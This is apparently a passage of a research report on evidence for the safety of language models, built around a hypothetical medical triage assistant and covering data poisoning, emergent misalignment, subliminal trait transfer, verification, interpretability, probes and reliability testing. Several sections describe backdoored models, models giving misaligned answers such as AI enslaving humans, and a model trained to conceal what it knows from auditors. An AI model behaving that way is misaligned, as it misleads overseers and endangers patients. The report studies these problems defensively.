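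Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Qwen3's, so 250 documents may not be enough for the biggest commercial models.

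Still, the result undermines a common way of checking data. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts review a subset of the examples, which makes sense if errors are reasonably common. But if a corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an auditor reads 10,000 at random, the chance that she will see any of the 250 is about 1 in 400. Software could search the whole corpus, but someone would have to know what to search for.

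### When a narrow lesson changes everything else

A careful enough auditor could remove a poisoned document. It is harder to deal with data that looks limited to one subject but changes the model's behaviour on others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave answers the researchers judged to be misaligned about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original model never did so on the same questions. The researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

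In one control, the researchers kept the same flawed code but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become misaligned. This is a problem for auditing data by its content, because someone who examined only the assistant's code would have found no difference between the two datasets.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect with other material in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. They found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. An OpenAI team led by Miles Wang offered a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified patterns of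 activity inside the model that correspond to something like a malicious character, and argued that the narrow training strengthens these patterns, which then affect answers on every subject. They also found that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore the model's normal behaviour.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that training on ordinary datasets with no harmful content could weaken a model's refusals, although by less than training on harmful ones did. The triage company does not intend to train on bad medical advice, so it is more likely to face this milder problem.

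### Traits that pass through meaningless data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues describe a case in which reading the training data, however carefully, would reveal nothing wrong. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain sequence, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

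The researchers got a similar result with a harmful trait, using a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Even after they removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message that any reader could decode.

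A simplified version of the mathematics shows why a shared origin matters. Let θ be the weights that both models start with, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is a small change. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change as its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training nudges the student to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

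s = η Jᵀ J d,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, and moves it towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. This holds whether the input is about numbers, owls or anything else. The argument would fail if the two models began with different weights, because the same change in outputs would correspond to different changes in weights. Real fine-tuning involves many steps and sampled text, so the argument explains the experiment but doesn't guarantee the result in every case.

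The conditions for this effect can easily arise by accident. A company with too few real consultations might use its supplier's model to write some, then fine-tune another copy of that model on them. If the first copy had an unwanted behaviour, the second could acquire it even if clinicians had approved every line of the text. A record of which model wrote the data may therefore be more useful for guarding against this than another review of the data itself.

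### Evidence about the old model

Fine-tuning, like an update by the supplier, produces a different model, so the supplier's safety test results for the original do not automatically apply to it. Most of the model's behaviour will probably stay the same, but an assurer who relies on those results needs evidence that it has done so.

The triage company's questions about doses test only the change it wanted from fine-tuning. To find unwanted changes, it also has to rerun tests on subjects it never meant to affect, such as whether the assistant still recognises a stroke, protects other patients' details and responds properly to someone who mentions suicide. Running the same questions through the old and new versions would help, since any difference needs an explanation. If the company doesn't have access to the supplier's tests, it will have to write its own.

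McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety practice scrutinizes the decision to deploy a system more than later updates. With conventional software, an engineer can often argue from the design that changing one part won't affect another. Engineers can't make a comparable argument when training on a few thousand examples adjusts weights that the model uses for everything.

The EU's training data summaries won't show how a modified model behaves. If a company changes a model so much that the law treats the company as the provider of a new one, its summary needs to cover only the data used for the change and name the original model. A reader would then have two summaries, one of the original model's data and one of the data used to change it.

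### Filtering, provenance and attribution

Developers can still use training data to make some claims about a model much more plausible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence for this. It tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before training would keep a model ignorant of it. The study compared models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous material and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Protections added after training were more than ten times as easy to undo.

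This is better than most evidence about data because the researchers changed only the training data and measured the difference. However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also better suited to subjects that a model can do without. A triage assistant needs to know about chest pain, so its developers can't remove that subject to prevent bad advice about it.

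Provenance records, which document where data came from and who handled it, can support narrower claims. They can help identify who could have tampered with a document, but they can't show that it is harmless. They are valuable for fine-tuning data, which developers often buy from outside contractors. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a log of every decision in collecting and preparing data, and the triage company could keep one for its 5,000 consultations with little effort. For text taken from the open web, the record may contain only the date a crawler copied the page.

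Data attribution is the search for the training examples that influenced a model's answer. The ideal test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but retraining a large model takes far too much computation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead estimated the effect mathematically, for models with up to 52 billion weights. Their estimates rely on several approximations, and they could search only part of the training data.

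Searching the training data for matching text takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. Within seconds, it finds which parts of a model's answer appear word for word among trillions of training tokens. If the triage assistant ran on such a model and told a patient that antacids cure chest pain, an investigator might find a web page with that sentence. The paper warns that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model could have learned the claim from many other pages that word it differently, so removing the matching page might not change the answer.

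## Inspecting the network by proof and by interpretability

A model's weights are the result of training, whereas the training data shows only what went into it. In one respect the weights are the best evidence an assurer could have, because together with the text so far they determine the probability of every possible next token. Anyone who has the weights can record every number in the computation and repeat it at will, which nobody can do with a doctor's brain. But it is hard to get from billions of numbers to a claim about missed emergencies. Researchers in formal verification treat the network as a mathematical function and try to prove something about it, while interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers mean.

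### The form of a proof

To prove something about a network f, an engineer has to define a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. The claim is then

for every x in X, f(x) is in S.

A standard example is ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. An engineer might let X be every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and let S exclude any output that amounts to "carry on". Testers could try only a few of these infinitely many situations, whereas a proof would cover them all, so verification appeals to people who need far stricter bounds than testing can support.

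A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It may complete the proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside S), or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether every input in X gives an output in S.

### Pushing a set through a network

Since a verifier can't try infinitely many inputs, it calculates what happens to the whole set at once, usually by overestimating the range of possible outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the overestimate satisfies the property, the real network must satisfy it too. If the overestimate violates the property, the real network may still satisfy it, as a very small network shows.

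Suppose a network has one input, x, and two units that each compute ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. An engineer wants to prove that the output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that the output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is too wide to prove the engineer's claim, even though the claim is true, because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x.

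Better methods keep that information. One such method uses a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a sequence of linear expressions with shared terms. The input becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Both units then equal 0.5 + 0.5e, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0.

The problem returns if x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, because ReLU bends at 0 and a linear expression can't follow the bend. Over this range ReLU(x) lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The verifier can therefore write the units as

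0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25a and 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25b,

where a and b are new unknowns between −1 and 1 that stand for the error in each approximation. The difference is 0.25(a − b), which could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. This is half as wide as the naive answer, but still too wide. To finish the proof, the verifier has to split the problem in two. When x is negative, both units are 0. When x is positive, both equal x. The difference is 0 either way.

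Splitting is exact but can require an enormous amount of computation. If n units could each be on either side of their bend, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so the worst case is about 10⁹⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid checking nearly all of these individually, because many units can't cross their bend while x stays in a small region, and because one good bound can settle a whole group of cases.

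Depth makes the bounds looser. For example, if each layer takes two numbers and returns their sum and difference, two layers together double each number. Inputs between −1 and 1 then have a true output range of [−2, 2], but the naive method doubles the range at every layer and gets [−4, 4]. After 20 layers, its range is about 1,000 times too wide. Zonotopes would get this example exactly right because it contains no bends, but in a real network every bend they approximate adds another unknown like a or b. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that the growth of these unknowns with depth makes one such method unworkable even for BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards.

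### How large a network can be

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in an international competition. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of the networks in the competition:

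| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class is right for every point in a box with 30 dimensions |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable across ranges of five inputs |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each of 3,072 colour values changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if some or all of 150,528 input values change |

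VGG-16 was the largest network. A current open language model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion weights, nearly 2,900 times as many. That ratio understates the difficulty, because language models are transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers each, and their proposers simplified them to make verification feasible. Qwen3.5 is about five million times their size. The competition also included image generators, some built partly from transformers, in a group whose largest network has 68 million weights. However, these generators take only five numbers as input.

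Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this has drawbacks. In one set of tests that Ladner and colleagues report, the winning verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about specially trained image classifiers, and ran out of time on 5% of them. One of these classifiers labelled 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 66.0%. The verifier timed out on 6.6% of problems for this network and 14.3% for a wider version.

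An assurer would also have to trust the verifier, which is software with its own bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 entrants, although the winner had only one and an unfinished entry accounted for most of the rest. The runner-up had none, even though two researchers had produced it in two months by having a language model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claimed proof is harder, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs in a form that other software can check. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which differs slightly from the rounded arithmetic of the computers that run the networks.

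### Too many prompts and no definition of a good answer

Prompts, like answers, are too numerous to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 100 tokens long. A verifier can check a whole set of inputs at once, even an infinite set such as the points in a small box. But the set must have a convenient shape, and the set of everything a patient might type during a heart attack does not have one.

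The sentence classifier in the table is one attempt to work around this problem. The researchers use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then train a small network, with 4,000 weights, to sort these lists into two classes. One of their two datasets is about medical questions to chatbots. They generate several rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use the verifier to try to prove that the small network classifies everything in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model itself. The researchers suggest using classifiers like this as verified filters for larger systems, which seems a reasonable goal for a network this small.

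In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) expected that verifying a network directly from its weights would not work well in practice at the scale of language models. They also noted that most existing methods assumed a network always gives the same output for the same input. Three years later, no one has verified a large language model over a wide range of prompts, but researchers have found a way to prove narrower claims about one prompt at a time.

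*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt will pass a checker, which is any program that always returns the same verdict on the same finished answer. The method builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the triage company wants the assistant to recommend emergency care in reply to a particular message. The search has so far found complete answers that do so with a total probability of 0.90, and complete answers that don't with a total of 0.02. The other 0.08 belongs to answers it hasn't finished exploring. The true probability of an acceptable answer must then be between 0.90 and 0.98, and further searching can only narrow that range.

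This works on large models because the program only has to run the network, not analyze sets of inputs. Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, checking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. Given the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on sampling did. They also put requests inside randomly chosen adversarial instructions and found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of such instructions were risky for every model and task.

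Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder. To show that the assistant fails on a message no more than once in 10,000 times, the program has to find acceptable answers whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9999. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer has a probability of about two in ten billion, so the program would have to examine billions of answers. The triage company could avoid this by having the model choose one of four fixed replies, each represented by a single token. If the supplier let the company see the probabilities, one run of the network would then give the exact probability of each reply, but the result would apply to only one message from one patient.

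Even a verifier that could instantly prove any true statement about the model would not determine what the company should prove. S would still be undefined, because a general-purpose model's tasks are open-ended. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are relative to whichever checker someone has chosen. Restricting the assistant to four messages defines S, but X is still a problem, because the claim is about patients who need emergency care and the network receives only what they type. One patient with a heart attack and another with indigestion may both write "tight chest since lunch", so no set of texts can contain all the emergencies and no other cases.

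The claim is also about how often the assistant fails, which depends on how often patients send each kind of message. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that research on certifying transformers has focused on whether small changes to an input alter the output, which is a different problem from providing guarantees about rare events.

### Guaranteed safe AI

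Some researchers think AI systems should be designed around proof from the beginning. Their "guaranteed safe AI" proposals typically have three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system's proposed actions will meet the specification according to the model.

The best argument for making an AI system supply a proof with each plan is that it may not require anyone to understand the network. A small, well-understood program can check the proof, regardless of how the system produced the plan. This could work well where engineers already have good equations for the physical system, as they do for much of a power grid. A plan that would cause an overload would fail the check.

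For triage, someone would have to describe how heart attacks, panic attacks and indigestion produce symptoms, how people report those symptoms, and what they do after reading the assistant's advice. Any mistake in this description of the world would undermine the guarantee, because the proof would assume the description was correct. The engineers would have to observe patients to get evidence that it was accurate. Proof would still be useful, but it would move much of the assurance problem from the network to the description of the world.

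Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative and doubt that anyone can yet understand a learned system well enough to rule out faults. An advocate could reply that engineers don't need to understand the network if its outputs are checked. Even then, engineers would have to understand the world around the network, which is difficult for systems that deal with the public.

### Looking for meaning in the activity

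Interpretability researchers have the less ambitious aim of learning what a network is doing on inputs they can observe. They don't usually claim to have proved anything.

Most of their methods use the network's hidden states. As a language model processes text, every layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each token, and later layers use these numbers to work out what comes next. The simplest way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe on it. The triage company, if it had the weights, could take 2,000 past messages that doctors had marked as emergencies or not, run each through the model, and record the hidden state h at the last token. It would then fit a vector w and a number b so that

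w · h + b

is positive for emergencies and negative for everything else. If this formula also worked on new messages, the company would have learned that the model's hidden states distinguish emergencies from other cases. It wouldn't have learned that the model uses that distinction when it chooses a recommendation.

A probe can find only what its makers thought to look for. Researchers would like a list of everything a hidden state represents, but they can't get it by reading the units one by one, because a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It is a second network, which converts the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

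z = φ(Wₑh + bₑ), h ≈ W_d z + b_d.

Here z is the list of features, φ is a function such as ReLU, and training sets the other quantities. Training also penalises the network for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any given token, and these tend to be easier to interpret. Another language model then labels each feature, for example "chest pain" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", based on the texts that activate it.

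A transcoder is a similar network that approximates one of the model's calculations instead of rebuilding a hidden state. Researchers can use transcoders for circuit tracing, which follows how some features activate others as the model produces an answer. For example, they might find that "chest pain" and "older adult" both strengthen a feature for "heart attack", which makes "999" a more likely continuation.

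Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that the features and circuits in interpretability accounts often belong to a replacement network, which only approximates the model. Such an account may therefore look like stronger evidence in a safety case than it is. Other methods trace circuits in the model itself, but according to Ladner and Althoff they don't yet scale to the most capable language models.

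### What would make an interpretation count as evidence

An assurer who receives a diagram of a circuit needs to know whether it matches the model's computation (faithfulness), how much of that computation it includes (coverage), and how often the method that produced it misses something dangerous (miss rate). Current methods either do poorly on each of these criteria or haven't been measured on it.

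Ladner and Althoff tested how stable features are when someone rewords a sentence. In their main example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen relate to that sense of "culture". After they swap in a synonym, the most active features relate to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second. They repeated the test with sparse autoencoders or transcoders for five small open models, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, averaged over the layers, about 11 of the 20 remained after the worst single-word changes they found, and fewer than five remained after another model rephrased the sentence. For Gemma 2 2B's sparse autoencoder, about 17 remained after the single-word changes and about 14 after the rephrasing.

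Some of this instability may be real, since a model can process two similar sentences differently. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token in 21% of the single-word cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the difference between the replacement and the original across a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs. This difference was substantial throughout GPT-2 and larger in later layers. Training the sparse autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the bound on its error by about 90%, but they could still prove the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

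Zhang and colleagues report a similar problem with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which tokens it draws information from. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head would keep attending to the same token if the numbers representing the sentence changed by up to 0.0005. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other. Two components with the same label can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they behave as the label describes.

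The proof is weaker than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues' calibration puts a disturbance two to four times as large as the one they checked at only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest alternative token. The region they checked, though it contains infinitely many points, therefore probably contains no sentence other than the original. Their results for deeper layers also depend partly on errors estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which many engineers would hesitate to call proof. Each example took about 45 minutes on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights.

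Coverage is harder to assess because nobody has a complete list of what a model represents. Ladner and Althoff warn that a replacement network with too few features may have none for the unsafe behaviour an auditor is looking for. They also cite two findings that cast doubt on treating features as a catalogue of what the model represents. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data can learn different features. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a model with random weights, which had learned nothing, the automatic labels for the features scored about as well as they do for a trained model.

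The miss rate determines how much reassurance an assurer can take from finding nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and an inspection that never raises false alarms finds none. If the inspection misses 40% of backdoors, the remaining probability is

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02,

so her concern falls from one in 20 to about one in 50. If it misses 95% of them, the probability barely changes. Without a miss rate she can't do the calculation, and a clean report could mean almost anything.

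### Hunting for planted secrets

Researchers can measure a miss rate only if they know what there was to find, so they have begun to hold auditing games. In these games, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, habit or piece of knowledge, and an auditor tries to discover it. Researchers can then see how much a tool helps by comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives an example of what access to a model's internals can add. One of its models encodes the user's gender but has been trained not to reveal it. When asked directly, the model refuses to confirm that it has this information, and someone with only API access would see just the refusal. During the refusal, however, the model's internal activity contains strong signals of the concealed answer, "female", which methods for reading hidden states can detect.

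This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the researchers knew the correct answer and could check the method against it. It also gives a regulator a reason to ask for access to weights. But the auditors knew roughly what kind of secret to look for, and the model's makers had deliberately installed it by narrow fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results in such games can vary significantly with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours helps as much with those that arise naturally.

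The triage company mainly worries that its model has a natural tendency, not planted by anyone, to mistake heart attacks for indigestion. If the model does have this tendency, it might be a small weakness spread over thousands of ways of describing pain, rather than a single secret that a tool could find. A tool that found 90% of planted secrets would be valuable for detecting sabotage, but a safety case could not use that figure as the chance of finding this weakness.

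### Probes that run while the model answers

Probes have turned out to be more practical than full explanations because people can use a hidden state as a warning signal without explaining it. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that reads hidden states from several layers at every token and gives continuous scores for what the user seems to want, whether the answer is becoming unsafe, and whether the model is making things up. The model already computes these hidden states, so the probe adds less than 0.5% overhead, whereas a separate filter would need to process the text again. Ant Group has released versions for 29 open models and reports that these perform about as well as leading separate filters, and sometimes better.

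To train the probe, Ant Group collected questions and answers with labels such as "safe", "unsafe" and "hallucinated". Most of these labels apply to a whole answer, but the probe has to score each token as it appears, and an unsafe answer may begin harmlessly. The training method therefore gives more weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as most risky, once its scores differ enough for this to be meaningful. Ant Group also wrote pairs of harmful and harmless questions that share much of their vocabulary, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words.

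In the terms of the York white paper, SingProbe is an intrinsic control, but the evidence that it works is extrinsic. Its developers tested it on labelled answers and counted its mistakes, as they would have done with an external filter. It is more useful to an assurer than most interpretability findings because its miss rate on a test set is known. That rate is only as reliable as the labels, though. Several language models supplied or checked many of the training labels, and Ant Group discarded examples when the models' safety verdicts differed. Those may be the cases in which a patient most needs the probe to be right.

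Because a probe reads the model's own hidden states, it can also miss an emergency for the same reason the model does. If the model doesn't recognise "a bit tight since lunch" as a possible heart attack, its hidden states may contain no sign of danger for the probe to detect. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two supposedly separate components fail in the same way on the same case. A probe is probably better at catching cases where the model represents the danger but still gives a bad answer. The triage company could estimate how often each happens by running the probe on known emergencies that the assistant got wrong. It would need an open model or a cooperative supplier, and it would have to repeat the work, and perhaps retrain the probe, whenever the weights changed.

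### Reading the model's written reasoning

A chain of thought seems much easier to inspect than the network itself, since it is in English and people without the weights can often read it. It can also influence the answer that follows. A model may be unable to solve a long problem without writing down the intermediate steps, in which case those steps probably contain much of the reasoning.

A model's written reasoning isn't a record of its computation, which takes place in the hidden states. The model may have been leaning toward an answer before it wrote anything, or it may respond to a detail that its written reasoning never mentions. Since training rewards what people rate highly, a model could also learn to produce reasoning that sounds careful without becoming more careful.

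An assurer can test how closely a model's answer follows from its chain of thought. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models by fixing a chain of thought and calculating bounds on the probability that the answer that followed would satisfy their checker. Faithfulness to the reasoning varied greatly between tasks and between models, so a good result for one model on one task can't be assumed to hold for another model or task.

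The triage company could run a simpler version of this test. It could take a chain of thought that dismisses a heart attack because the patient is 25, change the age to 70 in both the message and the reasoning, and have the model write the rest. If the recommendation stayed the same, the stated reason probably didn't determine it. The company could also search its transcripts for cases in which the reasoning mentions a possible heart attack but the assistant recommends an antacid. Each would be a clear fault, whatever was happening inside the network. Transcripts in which the reasoning and the recommendation are both sensible would be weaker evidence, because the assistant could write equally sensible reasoning when it misjudges a patient.

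## What testing and experience in use can establish

The triage company could run many tests without seeing inside the model, such as changing a patient's age to see whether the recommendation changes. The assurer can't learn how often the assistant misses an emergency by inspecting the network, so she might give it many emergencies and count the misses. This count can support a bound on failures, but a much weaker one than the same count would support for software that engineers understand.

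### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

The probability of failure on demand, p, is the chance that a system fails on one random request from those it will meet in use. If the requests are independent, the system passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assurer who wants 95% confidence that p is below some limit needs enough tests that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

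(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small p the left side is close to e^(−np), so np must be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The assurer therefore needs about 3/p tests without a failure. If she allows one failure, she has to include the probability of exactly one, and the condition becomes

e^(−np) (1 + np) ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 4.7/p tests.

| Limit on p | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
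|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the triage claim) | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The triage company's 30,000 tests all have to be emergencies, because its claim is about emergencies. If it tested on consultations of every kind and one in 50 was an emergency, it would need 1.5 million consultations.

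The company also has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans 30,000 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 47,000. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. The company would probably want to fix the failure by changing the prompt or retraining the model, but that would produce a different assistant, and the company would need to start counting again.

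The bottom row of the table shows why aircraft makers can't rely on testing alone. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could show that complex software met requirements this strict before it went into use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought the basic message still held, and some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and a newer British reactor design needed 10⁻⁹.

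Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The two say they never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is practical. They add that as computing gets cheaper, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment is sound and whether the oracle, which decides if the system passed each test, is correct.

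Language models have reached that point. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates that generating 11,250 short answers from a small model and having another model grade them costs $0.95. At that price, 3 million tests would cost about $250. A clinician who spent two minutes on each of the triage company's 30,000 transcripts would need 1,000 hours.

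### Why understanding a system makes its tests worth more

A system that has passed n tests may well fail one of the next n. Suppose the assurer starts with no idea what p is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability that the system also passes the next m is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Bloomfield and Rushby state that if a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about 50%. The chance that it will run for another 10n hours without a failure is only about 9%.

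Engineers who have examined a design have information besides the test results. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, they are 95% confident that the system contains no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this confidence with the test results, so the engineers can expect about 10n more failure-free hours instead of n. It is called conservative because it assumes the worst about anything they haven't justified.

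A simple version shows where the extra hours come from. Let c be the prior confidence that the system has no faults and will therefore never fail. If it does have faults, let x be the chance that it would get through the n tests anyway. Once it has passed them, the probability that it also passes the next kn is

[c + (1 − c) xᵏ⁺¹] / [c + (1 − c) x].

The assurer doesn't know x, so she uses whichever value makes the result smallest.

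| Prior confidence in no faults | Minimum chance of passing n more | Minimum chance of passing 10n more |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The probability in the bottom row is below 50% because someone who has no prior confidence in the system and assumes the worst can't rule out that it passed by luck. Most of the 96% in the top row comes from the engineers' confidence in the design, since even without any tests, a 95% chance of having no faults would mean at least a 95% chance of never failing.

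An assurer of a language model has little to put in the first column. Nobody can examine billions of weights and justify 95% confidence that they contain no fault that would cause a missed emergency. Strictly speaking, c is zero for most language models, because they give every possible token a nonzero probability, so the software could sample a disastrous answer. The assurer could replace "no faults" with "a failure rate too low to matter", but she would still need a reason to believe it. Without intrinsic evidence, she has no argument from the design, and her tests support less than they would for conventional software.

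An assessor might try to get prior confidence from experience with similar models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method, HIP-LLM, that lets her include such beliefs even when they are vague. In the paper's example, she thinks a model succeeds on 80–90% of reasoning tasks, and her belief carries as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. That would help if she had only 100 tests, but it would hardly affect a claim that needs 30,000.

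### Extending a first release on its own record

Even with prior confidence, nobody can test an aircraft system for its whole working life before selling it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest bootstrapping instead. In its first year, a new system might run for only 100,000 hours across a few aircraft. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would support that much use. If the first year also passed without failure, it would support about a million more hours, which could cover a larger fleet the next year.

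If the triage company had similar confidence in its assistant, 2,000 test emergencies without a miss would support using it for a first year with 20,000 emergencies. Without that confidence, the same tests imply a 50% chance that the assistant will handle the next 2,000 emergencies, about five weeks' worth, without a miss.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. He also points out that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider this ethical, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. The triage company can't make that claim, so its first patients would be providing evidence it should have had before the release.

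The company could instead run the assistant alongside its nurses, showing patients only the nurse's advice and comparing it with the assistant's recommendation. At 20,000 emergencies a year, collecting 30,000 would take 18 months. This is slow, but it would give the company realistic cases without exposing anyone to the assistant's mistakes.

### Which requests, and how often

All these calculations assume that the tests come from the system's operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands it meets in use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" doesn't sample from this profile. If an engineer makes up 30,000 descriptions of heart attacks, they will probably be clearer than the ones real patients give, and she won't know how often patients describe their symptoms in each way.

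A model's overall success rate is a weighted average,

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … ,

where θ is its success rate on one type of task and w is the share of requests of that type. Suppose the triage assistant misses one in 100,000 emergencies when patients describe typical symptoms and one in 500 when they are vague. If 1% of emergencies come with vague descriptions, it misses about three in 100,000 overall, which is well inside the limit of one in 10,000. If the share is 10%, it misses about two in 10,000 and fails. The assistant is the same in both cases.

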